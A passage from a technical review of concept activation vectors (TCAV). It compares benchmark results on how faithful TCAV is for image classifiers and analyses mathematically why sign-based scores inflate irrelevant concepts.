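| 40% | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| 50% | 96% | 78% | 18 |
| 60% | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 70% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 80% | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 100% | 95% | 93% | 2 |

For each explanation method, they calculated the contrast between each of these networks and the one trained with a dog in every picture. TCAV's contrasts correlated most strongly with the drop in accuracy, with GradCAM again a close second. The contrasts for most of the other methods barely changed. For example, the outline of the dog stayed visible in the guided backpropagation maps whether or not the network needed it.

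A correlation doesn't depend on a method's scale, so this is stronger evidence for TCAV than the ranking by MCS. But the drop in accuracy stays between 14 and 21 points until the dog is in 60% of the classes and then disappears abruptly. A score of 1 for the first six networks and 0 for the other four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the drop. The experiment therefore shows that TCAV can tell which networks rely on the dog, but it is much weaker evidence that TCAV can measure how strongly they rely on it.

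### High scores for small effects

Goyal and colleagues could test the size of TCAV scores because they knew the true causal concept effect (CaCE). In their 2019 experiments with BARS, the images of red and green bars, they varied how often each colour appeared with each orientation, trained a network on each version, and measured the effect of colour by recolouring the bars.

They did the same with photographs, using BAM's pasting method. The network classified scenes as bathrooms or showers, and the concept was an object pasted at a fixed size and position. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because, with scenes that looked more different, the network did not use the object and the true effect was zero.

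The split in the table is the percentage of each class that had the concept. For the bars, the concept is red and the classes are horizontal and vertical. For the scenes, the classes are bathroom and shower.

| Images | Split | True effect | VAE, decoder only | VAE, encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
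| Bars | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99/50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 95/5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Scenes | 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The TCAV score is always higher than the true effect. Only part of the gap comes from the different scales. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 0.76 in the first row becomes 0.52, still far above the true effect of zero.

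However, TCAV's scores increase with the true effect in both groups, except for one tie, so it ranks the networks in nearly the right order. Of the four scene networks, the one that relied most on the object also had the highest score.

The conditional difference also ranks the networks correctly, although it measures only how a network's output differs between images with and without the concept, whatever the cause. In these experiments, the networks that used the concept most were generally trained on data in which concept and label were most strongly correlated, so a method that detected only this correlation could rank them correctly.

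Networks that ignore the concept are more revealing. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0 in the network that had learned to ignore it despite a 90/10 split. Together with the 60/40 network and the one trained on balanced colours, this makes three networks in which the true effect of colour was zero:

| Split of red between horizontal and vertical bars | True effect | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
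| 60/40 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 1.0 |

The TCAV score rises with the correlation between colour and label, although the network's use of colour doesn't change. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this correlation probably distorted the TCAV score in the 90/10 case. That would not explain the score of 0 on balanced data, which is also not neutral.

The VAE columns contain estimates for cases where nobody can repaint the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that generates an image from a code. Goyal and colleagues trained one that also takes the class and the concept as inputs. In the decoder-only version, they picked a random code, generated one image with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's outputs. In the other version, they encoded a real image, generated a counterpart with the concept switched,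 and compared it with the original.

The decoder-only estimates were very accurate, with an average error of about 0.03 for the bars and 0.04 for the scenes. The version with the encoder was much less accurate, with an average error of about 0.2 for both. On the scenes, it did worse on average than the conditional difference, whose error was 0.15. So the advantage of estimating the effect with generated images depended heavily on how Goyal and colleagues generated them.

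The results for photographs of celebrities follow the same pattern. The network classified faces as male or female, and the concept was blond hair. Nobody could produce a true counterpart of each photograph, so the researchers used StarGAN, an image-editing network, to change the hair colour. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the training data were blond, the estimated effect was 0.049 and the TCAV score was 0.755. When 99% of the women and 50% of the men were blond, the estimated effect was 0.176 and the TCAV score was 0.953.

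TCAV did better on coloured handwritten digits. As Goyal and colleagues weakened the link between colour and digit, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 and the TCAV score from 0.16 to 0.117. These TCAV scores are far below 0.5, so Goyal and colleagues presumably combined the results for 13 colours and ten digits in some other way, which makes the scores hard to compare with those for the bars.

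### Signals planted in medical images

In the experiments so far, the analyst is assumed to know which concept to test. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the analyst doesn't know. They used hand X-rays, from which the network had to estimate the bones' age category, as well as knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training data, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class only. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

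To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" only if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class. Because this test changes the input directly, it provides a clear ground truth.

A radiologist marked regions of the hand X-rays that doctors examine when they judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues used these regions as ordinary concepts alongside the planted signals. Each concept had 325 example images, and they trained each CAV 100 times. They compared the distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

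When the concept tested was the planted signal itself, the TCAV scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, even though the networks relied on the blur. This error is the opposite of the one on the bars.

For the ordinary concepts alone, TCAV scores showed no significant difference between spurious and normal networks. An analyst who tested only the wrist and the finger joints would have had no reason to suspect the tag. The same limitation applies to every method in which the user chooses the concepts, however accurate its scores.

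Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that TCAV raised few false alarms, meaning it rarely suggested that a normal network relied on a planted signal. That seems to contradict the results on the bars. One possible reason is that the normal networks were trained on images without the signals, whereas the bar networks were trained on images that all contained colour, so they could have encoded it. The evidence for few false alarms is also rather weak. The false-alarm measure compares explanations from normal and spurious networks, and the paper's table shows no significant difference between them, but by the paper's own definition similar explanations would be a bad sign.

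A user study followed, in which 200 people judged a classifier of dog breeds. The researchers told half of the groups about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Participants said how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
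|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Those who saw the scores without a warning gave it a middling 3, lower than their rating of the normal network but not a rejection. It seems people can use TCAV scores to confirm a suspicion. This partly fills the gap left by the 2017 experiment, in which nobody saw the scores.

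*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded to this study by proposing a different way to compare the explanations of spurious and normal networks, and argued that some methods may detect unknown signals after all. A statistical comparison may find a difference, but an analyst with a single network has no normal version to compare it with.

### Networks trained on one medical concept

A more recent test suggests that the results also depend on the type of network and the software. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used close-up photographs of skin lesions and seven features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular pigmentation. They trained each network to detect one feature, so they knew which concept should rank highest. To keep the other six features from predicting the target feature,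 they paired images that had high and low values of the target but similar values of the other six.

There were 16 such networks, four for each of four features. TCAV passed for a network if, in at least six of eight settings, the target had the highest average score of the seven concepts and differed significantly from random CAVs. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks. All 11 were among the 12 with the ResNet-50 architecture, and TCAV failed for all four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. A method that used generated images to change one feature at a time found the target in all 16 networks.

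Rahman and colleagues also ran the Captum library's TCAV implementation, with its default settings, on three of these networks. It failed for all three, and 95.8% of its scores across all the networks they tried were exactly 0 or 1. They had used the last layer, and in some of their architectures only linear steps follow it, so a single CAV could only score 0 or 1. The failure was due more to the choice of layer than to the library.

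When networks of the same architecture were trained from different random starting points, the correlation between their TCAV profiles was only about 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the method based on generated images. This casts some doubt on the reliability of TCAV scores, because if the networks had really differed that much in what they used, the other method should have found larger differences too.

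They also trained a network on shuffled melanoma labels, so that no feature could help it predict them. The largest deviation of its TCAV scores from those of random CAVs was 83% of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit they had set in advance. The comparison is a little unfair to TCAV because the shuffled network did respond to the images, though very weakly. Its logits had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers. When adjusted for this difference, the other method also exceeded the limit, at 47%. But TCAV users can't make this adjustment because the score ignores magnitude.

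### Why the same data gave two verdicts

The disagreement is easiest to examine on BAM. Yang and Kim ranked TCAV first on BAM images, but Schrouff and colleagues got much less favorable results when they tested it on the same kind of images in 2021. They found that TCAV typically gave irrelevant concepts a score of either 0 or 1, and that these scores were statistically significant. Their own method, ICS, gave irrelevant concepts scores close to zero.

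The two papers treat layers differently. Yang and Kim calculated a TCAV score for each of several layers and averaged those that passed the significance test. Suppose a concept scores 1 in all four layers of a network where it is relevant, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 in a network where it is irrelevant. The second network's average is 0.5, so the MCS is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which looks perfect. The contrasts for the individual layers are 0, 1, 0 and 1, all of which are wrong. Averaging can therefore hide errors that would affect an analyst who uses a single layer.

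The significance test can make the average TCAV score even less accurate for an irrelevant concept. The test rejects layers where the score is close to neutral, but a neutral score is correct for such a concept, so the average includes only the layers with misleading scores.

TCAV scores often differ between layers in practice. *GCAV* (2025) reports such differences in three well-known image networks and proposes combining the layers' CAVs into one. This made the scores more consistent but left their averages much the same, so it would not correct an average that was wrong to begin with.

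Schrouff and colleagues also calculated the MCS more strictly. They took the concept's score in the network that needs it and subtracted its highest score for any class in the other network. With ten classes and scores that are all either 0 or 1, a single 1 in the other network is enough to reduce the contrast to zero. They judged the result against an ideal of 0.5, while Yang and Kim counted a larger contrast as better. A contrast of 1 therefore improves a method's rank in the 2019 benchmark but counts as an error in the 2021 test.

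### A ranking, a neutral score or a size

The results of the other studies are fairly consistent once we consider what each study required TCAV to do. TCAV does best when it only has to rank networks or concepts. It distinguished networks that relied on the pasted dog from networks that didn't, and it usually identified the concept that a ResNet-50 had learned to detect. This matters because ranking concepts is one of TCAV's main uses, as Schnoor and colleagues observe.

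TCAV is bad at giving irrelevant concepts a neutral score. It gave an unused colour 0.76, and its scores deviated widely from neutral in the network with shuffled labels. It also can't measure the size of an effect. On the bars, it gave the same score of 0.96 for true effects of 0.39 and 0.47.

TCAV scores also depend on the example pictures used to make the CAV. Yang and Kim made theirs from 100 scenes with a dog and 100 scenes without a pasted object, so the dog was the main difference between the two sets. If the red examples in biased bar data are mostly horizontal, the classifier that produces the CAV can separate the sets partly by orientation. The "red" direction is then partly a "horizontal" direction, and a network that uses only orientation will respond to it.

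Rahman and colleagues had a similar problem with a feature called blue-whitish veil. Before they matched their images, they trained a network to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated veil values from the quarter with the lowest. Almost no images had any veil, so the two groups differed more in their blood vessels (by 1.22 standard deviations) than in veil (by 0.33). TCAV still ranked veil as the most important concept and so passed the test, but the pass was meaningless because the example pictures came from the same labels as the training data and had the same flaw. The generated images pointed to blood vessels and pigmentation, which were probably closer to what the network had learned.

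The remaining possible explanation is the correlation between concept and label. In the dog experiment, the dog became a less useful clue as it appeared in more scenes, and was useless when it appeared in all of them, so the correlation and the network's reliance on the dog fell together. A score that reflected only the correlation would also have fallen. Separating the two explanations requires a network that ignores a concept correlated with the label. Goyal and colleagues had two such networks, trained on the 60/40 and the 90/10 bars, and TCAV gave the unused colour a high score in both.

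## Why counting signs makes irrelevant concepts look important

The sign-based TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive. If the network does not use a concept, a small error in the CAV can determine the sign for every input in the class, and the score can then be 0 or 1 instead of 0.5.

### A small tilt in the last layer

Suppose a network has to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, and its last layer has only two activations. One records the bar's orientation and the other its colour. The logit for "vertical" is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant, with weights w = (4, 0), so the network ignores colour completely. Since only this linear step follows, the gradient is (4, 0) for every image, and every image has the same conceptual sensitivity:

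S(x) = w · v

A single CAV then gives a score of 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. Schrouff and colleagues show that using the probability instead of the logit multiplies w · v by the slope of the sigmoid. This slope varies between images but is always positive, so the score stays the same.

The CAV for orientation is (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of 4 and, correctly, a score of 1. The ideal CAV for colour is (0, 1), which gives a sensitivity of 0. But the analyst estimates the CAV from a limited number of pictures and will almost never get exactly (0, 1). The estimate might be (0.1, 0.995), which is less than six degrees off. The sensitivity is then 4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.4, and colour scores 1. An equally accurate estimate, (−0.1, 0.995), gives a sensitivity of −0.4 and a score of 0. Errors a thousand times smaller would give the same two scores.

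The sensitivities are not badly wrong, since the sensitivity to colour, 0.4, is only a tenth of the sensitivity to orientation, 4. Counting only their signs makes colour look as important as orientation.

A tilt of this size is quite ordinary. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, calculated how much a CAV varies when the analyst obtains it by subtracting one average from the other. Before rescaling to length one, its covariance is

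Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here Σ₁ is the covariance of the activations of the random examples, n₁ is their number, and Σ₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the concept examples. If each set has 50 pictures and the orientation activation has a variance of 1 in both, the error in the orientation entry of the CAV has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. With unlimited random examples, the variance would still be 0.02 from the 50 concept pictures alone, which is a standard deviation of 0.14. If the colour activation differs by 1.4 between the two sets, the typical tilt is then 0.14/1.4, or about 0.1, as in the example.

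### Layers with a varying gradient

Earlier layers are followed by non-linear steps, so the gradient differs between images and a single CAV can give a score between 0 and 1. The table shows four images with invented gradients whose colour entries average to zero.

| Gradient (orientation, colour) | S with ideal CAV (0, 1) | S with (0.1, 0.995) | S with (−0.1, 0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
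| (4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| (5, −0.6) | −0.60 | −0.10 | −1.10 |
| (3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | **0.5** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

The ideal CAV gives a score of 0.5, but tilting it slightly changes the score to 0.75 or 0.25. All four images have a large orientation entry, so the tilt shifts all four sensitivities in the same direction. The less the gradients differ, the closer the score gets to the all-or-nothing result of the last layer.

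Results from Schrouff and colleagues in 2021 fit this account. They repeatedly resampled the examples for a backpack pasted onto scenes and calculated the model contrast score each time. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, 95% of the contrasts lay between −0.11 and 0.61, while in the last layer, 95% lay between 0 and 1. The scores of irrelevant concepts on the bars also flipped between 0 and 1.

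### How an unused concept passes the test

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives 0.5 as the expected score when a network is insensitive to a concept. In the last layer, this can only be an average over many CAVs. If half of them point one way and half the other, half the scores are 1 and half are 0.

The average is 0.5 only if both tilts are equally common, and the usual procedure doesn't ensure this. Kim and colleagues draw new random examples for each run but reuse the concept pictures. If the green bars in the concept set happen to include a few more vertical ones than the random examples do, every run starts with a tilt towards "vertical".

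By the same formula, when each run uses 50 concept pictures and 50 random ones, the shared pictures and the fresh ones contribute equally to the variance of the tilt. If the errors are normally distributed, the average score of an unused concept over many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A test of whether this average differs from 0.5 will usually find that it does.

Current practice is open to the same error. *E-TCAV* (2026) uses 30 CAVs per concept and a two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05. If the neutral value is 0.5 and every score is 0 or 1, the result is significant when at least 21 of the 30 scores agree. Under the assumptions above, this would happen for about 65% of concept sets, even though the network ignores the concept. With the original paper's 500 runs and stricter threshold, it would happen for about 90%. More runs make the problem worse because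 they measure the shared tilt more precisely. Comparing with random CAVs, as the released code does, barely helps because their scores also average 0.5 here.

The test correctly detects that CAVs made from these concept pictures lean consistently to one side, but a consistent lean is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

### More examples, but not always a steadier score

Using more random examples makes the CAV and the sensitivities steadier, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score may stay as variable as before. They also proved that, with many random examples, the sensitivity of an image is approximately normally distributed.

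The score can stay variable because of the jump at zero, which Schnoor and colleagues analyse in *α-TCAV* with a simple model of one image. The sensitivity is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where μ is the value it would have without sampling noise. N here counts concept and random examples together, because they treat both as random. The chance of a positive sensitivity is

p = Φ(√N μ/σ)

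where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The image counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so the variance of its count is p(1 − p). For σ = 1, this gives:

| Examples (N) | Variance of the sensitivity | Variance of the count, μ = 0 | Variance of the count, μ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
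| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.006 |

For a perfectly neutral image, the count is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many examples the analyst collects. Its variance is 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. For a slightly positive image, the count eventually settles at 1, the same value as for a very strong concept.

All the images in a class score share one CAV, so the signs of images with a sensitivity near zero tend to flip together. If the signs were random but independent, averaging over many images would largely cancel out the randomness.

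Measurements by Wenkmann and Garreau suggest that how much the score varies also depends on how the analyst calculates the CAV. For one layer of a BERT-based film-review classifier, they fitted a curve to the variance of the score as a function of N, the number of random examples. With logistic regression, the curve was 0.329/N + 0.0226, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 at N = 300. When they calculated the CAV by subtraction, the curve was 0.449/N with almost no constant, which gives about 0.04 at the same N. With logistic regression, the fitted variance of the CAV itself, summed over its entries, also levelled off, at 0.096. Borderline examples may therefore not fully explain why the score varies in that layer.

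Using more concept pictures made the CAV and the sensitivities steadier, but the effect on the score was again less predictable.

### Splitting the examples

The usual remedy, which Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV, is to divide N examples into s batches of n, train a CAV on each batch, and average the s scores. Wenkmann and Garreau tried this with 2,000 random images and found that the variance of the average fell as they increased the number of batches. Doubling the number of batches multiplied the computing time by about 1.5.

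Each batch is smaller than the full set, however, so each CAV is noisier. In the model of a single image, the expected score falls from Φ(√N μ/σ) to Φ(√n μ/σ), which is closer to 0.5. With 400 examples, μ = 0.05 and σ = 1:

| Batches | Examples per batch | Expected score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.053 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.015 |

Schnoor and colleagues call the shift towards 0.5 a bias because they compare the score with the true sign of the sensitivity. The shift might help someone who wants to know how important the concept is, since a sensitivity of 0.05 is weak and a score of 0.60 is less misleading than 0.84. But the size of the shift depends on the batch size, which the analyst chooses and which has nothing to do with the network.

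The analyst also has to decide which images to split into batches. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the random images, so any tilt caused by the concept pictures remained in every batch. Schnoor and colleagues assume in their analysis that the concept pictures are split too. This makes the batches' errors independent, but splitting 50 concept pictures into five batches leaves only ten for each CAV.

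### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

Schnoor and colleagues' smooth alternative uses one CAV trained on all the examples. For a class with m inputs, the score is

α-TCAV = (1/m) × [Φ(αS(x₁)) + … + Φ(αS(xₘ))]

The number α sets how steeply an input's contribution rises from 0 to 1 as its sensitivity passes zero. As α grows, the formula approaches the ordinary sign count, and as α shrinks towards zero, every concept scores 0.5. For the network with w = (4, 0), the scores are:

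| Concept | CAV | S | Sign count | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colour | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Colour | (−0.1, 0.995) | −0.4 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

With α = 1, the two estimates for colour give 0.66 and 0.34 instead of 1 and 0, while orientation still scores almost exactly 1. With α = 10, the original problem returns. The choice of α = 1 is arbitrary because sensitivities have no natural scale. If the network's logits were ten times larger, α = 1 would give the results in the last column.

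*CEBaB* (2022), which tests explanations of language models, had already dropped the count of signs. It instead applies the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1, to the raw sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.4 would become 0.38 and one of 4 would become 0.999, but the result depends on the scale of the logits in the same way.

Schnoor and colleagues solve the problem of scale by measuring each sensitivity against its own sampling error. They recommend one of two values, depending on the purpose:

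- α† = √N/σ, for a score that can be read as a probability
- α* = √(N/(s − 1))/σ, for a score that reproduces the average of Multi-TCAV with s batches

The standard deviation of the sensitivity is σ/√N, so α† is Φ applied to the sensitivity divided by its standard deviation. If the analyst has no prior expectation about the sensitivity, α† is the probability that its true value is positive. For example, if the colour sensitivity is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the score is Φ(1) = 0.84.

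The other choice, α*, gives scores closer to 0.5 than α† does when s is greater than 2. With s = 5, α* is half as large as α†, and the same sensitivity gets a score of Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Under the model, the variance of the α* score for a neutral concept is about a third smaller than that of Multi-TCAV.

The gradient varies between images, so Schnoor and colleagues estimate a separate standard deviation for each image by combining its gradient with the covariance of the CAV, which they estimate once. They count an image with a gradient of exactly zero as 0.5, which removes the anomaly of treating zero as not positive.

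With either choice, the score indicates how certain the direction of the effect is, not how important the concept is. For a neutral image with μ = 0, the α† score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, a third of the variance of the sign count, but one neutral image in five would still score above 0.9 or below 0.1. And because α† grows with N, a tiny positive sensitivity eventually scores close to 1. If the true sensitivity is 0.01 and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.001, the score is Φ(10), which is practically 1. The same happens with α* if the number of batches stays fixed. Only a fixed α would still reflect the size of the effect, and then the analyst has to justify the scale.

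### Steadier scores for bird species

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They used a ResNet-18 with a newly trained non-linear classifier on top and examined ten attributes in ten species. For each setting, they drew 250 CAVs from 40, 160 or 400 examples. They then compared the sign count, Multi-TCAV with five batches, and both versions of α-TCAV.

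The sign count varied most from draw to draw, and α* varied least. Its average stayed close to that of Multi-TCAV, as the theory predicts. The variance of every method's class score fell as the number of examples grew, though generally more slowly than 1/N.

The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the older ones did, with a rank correlation close to 1 both between α* and Multi-TCAV and between α† and the sign count. A developer who only wants to know which concept ranks first would therefore rarely get a different answer by switching to them.

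The experiment measured accuracy by comparing the scores with the signs given by a reference CAV, built from a separate, larger set of examples. This shows how well a method works with a small sample, but the reference is itself a CAV. The experiment didn't measure how the network's output changes when the attribute changes in the photograph, so it can't establish that α-TCAV comes closer to the ground truth.

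### A stable score can still be wrong

The choice of reference mattered a good deal. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so the simple reference CAV, which separates birds with the attribute from birds without it, may partly separate the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore made a second, balanced reference CAV by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The share of photographs with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two references. α† performed best against the simple reference, while α* was generally more reliable against the balanced one.

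For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the balanced reference even rose slightly as the number of examples increased. The scores were converging on the direction in the examples, which partly reflected the difference between species. Collecting more examples of the same kind would make an analyst more confident in that direction without correcting it.

An older experiment shows that a sign can be consistent and still apparently wrong. *Cause and Effect* (2021) examined a network trained on captioned pictures in which no dog ever had the caption "cat". If the caption affected the dog score at all, it would be expected to lower it. Yet in the network's fifth layer, the sensitivity of the dog class to the "cat" caption was positive for every image tested. The sign-based score would therefore be 1, with no hint of a problem. The expectation is based on the training data and not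 on a direct test of the network, which could in principle have learned something odd. A smooth count would not have revealed the problem either, because it can bring the value for a positive sensitivity down towards 0.5 but never below.

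## When the concept direction itself is wrong

Conceptual sensitivity is the gradient multiplied by the CAV, so an error in the CAV affects every score computed from it, whether the score counts signs, smooths them or adds up magnitudes. More examples reduce the sampling noise in the CAV, as Schnoor and colleagues describe, but the CAV may still converge to the wrong direction.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

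Suppose a layer has two activations. They depend on a concept c, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and on a nuisance n, an unrelated property such as brightness:

activations = c × (1, 0) + n × (1, 1)

The first activation is c + n and the second is n alone. The rest of the network uses only the second, so the gradient of the output is (0, 1). Adding the concept to a picture changes the first activation but not the output, so the concept's true effect is 0.

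A linear classifier can't detect the concept reliably from the first activation alone, because that activation also contains n. Subtracting the second activation removes n, since (c + n) − n = c, so the best weights are (1, −1), and they detect the concept without error. The conceptual sensitivity along this direction is 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1, or −0.71 if the CAV is rescaled to length one. It is negative for every picture, so the sign-based score is 0 and the concept seems to lower the output consistently. Fresh random examples would give the same result, and it would pass the significance test.

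*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) borrows two terms from brain imaging for this distinction. The filter is the weights that best detect the concept, here (1, −1). The pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes, here (1, 0). The sensitivity along the pattern is 0, which is correct.

The usual accuracy check favours the filter, which is the wrong direction. If n is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, classifying pictures by their position along the pattern is correct only 69% of the time. An analyst who kept only CAVs with at least 90% accuracy would keep the filter and discard the pattern.

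To estimate the pattern, the analyst reverses the regression. The classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas the pattern comes from predicting each activation from the label:

pattern = Cov(activations, label) / Var(label)

With labels of 0 and 1, this is the average activation vector of the concept examples minus that of the other examples. So the subtraction method that some analysts use for speed also estimates the pattern, and it is usually called PatternCAV when used for this purpose. In the example, n cancels out if its average is the same in both sets, which leaves (1, 0).

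If n is on average 0.5 higher in the concept examples, perhaps because the striped pictures are a little brighter than the random ones, the difference of means becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5). The sensitivity is then 0.5 for every picture, so the sign-based score rises to 1 even though the concept still has no effect.

| Direction | Accuracy at detecting the concept | Sensitivity | True effect |
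|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, −1) | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Difference of means, brighter concept examples (1.5, 0.5) | 73% | 0.5 | 0 |

PatternCAV therefore protects against nuisances that vary independently of the concept, but not against those that accompany it in the example pictures. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path, wouldn't help in either case, because this network's gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. Better examples would help. If every concept picture were paired with one that differed only in the concept, n would be equal within each pair and the difference of means would be (1, 0) again.

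### Patterns in trained networks

It is unclear how far apart the two directions are in practice, but Wenkmann and Garreau got similar vectors from classifiers and subtraction, which suggests that the gap can be small. One possible reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that most classifiers include. As the penalty in ridge regression grows, the weights turn towards the difference of means, so the gap depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which analysts rarely report.

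*Navigating Neural Space* measures the gap between each CAV and the true concept direction, using images where the researchers could switch the concept on and off. They added a timestamp to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds from the FunnyBirds dataset, swapping single parts such as the beak. For each pair of images with and without the concept, the difference in activations gave the true direction. They then calculated its cosine similarity with each CAV. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

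In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine. This held for all three sets of images. But the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it, as expected from the two-activation example.

The scale of the activations also affects the classifier's vector. In a small simulation, the researchers multiplied the activation that carried the concept by 1,000. A thousandth of the weight on that activation then had the same effect, so the classifier's vector turned away from the concept while the concept's own direction became more pronounced. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the problem in the real networks but did not make the classifiers as accurate as the difference of means.

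The evidence on TCAV itself is weaker. The researchers trained networks on ten classes of cartoon bird, each defined by one part, with all other parts chosen at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. CAVs computed as the difference of means reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs fell short. But the test treated a score of 0 as just as good as a score of 1, and it included no irrelevant concepts, where TCAV usually fails. Every kind of CAV got a perfect result on ResNet18, but this is weak evidence if the activations came from the end of that network's last block, where a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

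A repair experiment is more persuasive because it uses the direction to change the network. The researchers trained networks further with a penalty equal to the squared conceptual sensitivity to the time stamp. If the CAV is the direction in which a time stamp moves the activations, this training should stop the network from reacting to time stamps. In VGG16, the stamp originally received 62% of the attribution in a heat map of the prediction. Penalising sensitivity along the classifier-based CAVs reduced this to 54–60%, while penalising it along the difference of means reduced it to 26%.

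The results for ResNet18 were more mixed. When every test image carried a time stamp, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the difference of means and to at most 60% with the other methods, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression repaired the model better, with 74% accuracy against 67%.

*Navigating Neural Space* acknowledges that the filter is still the right choice for detecting a concept. TCAV needs the pattern because it measures how the network's output changes when the concept changes.

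### Red triangles

The other source of error is a nuisance property that accompanies the concept, which is easiest to study when researchers control which properties occur together. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements for this purpose in 2024. Each image contains several simple objects, and a program sets the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of each. An image belongs to the class "striped triangles", for example, if at least one object is both striped and triangular. A network can't find such an object by checking for stripes and triangles separately, since the stripes may be on a square.

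Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on versions of the data that differed only in how red was associated with triangles. In the first version, all combinations were equally common. In the second, triangles were the only shape that could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle was not positive in the first network and slightly positive in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. They call this entanglement.

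Entanglement changed the scores for the class of striped triangles. Only stripes and triangles scored high across layers in the first network, but red did too in the second. Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for red misleading. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly, so red was evidently unnecessary.

As with the coloured bars, however, the network could still be using red even though its accuracy is perfect. In the second version of the data, every red object is a triangle, so the score for red may be partly right. Only repainting the triangles would show whether the network uses red.

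Concepts that exclude each other also get entangled, but in the opposite direction. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities. Moving along the CAV for red then also means moving away from blue and green, so the score for red partly measures the absence of other colours.

### Position and layer

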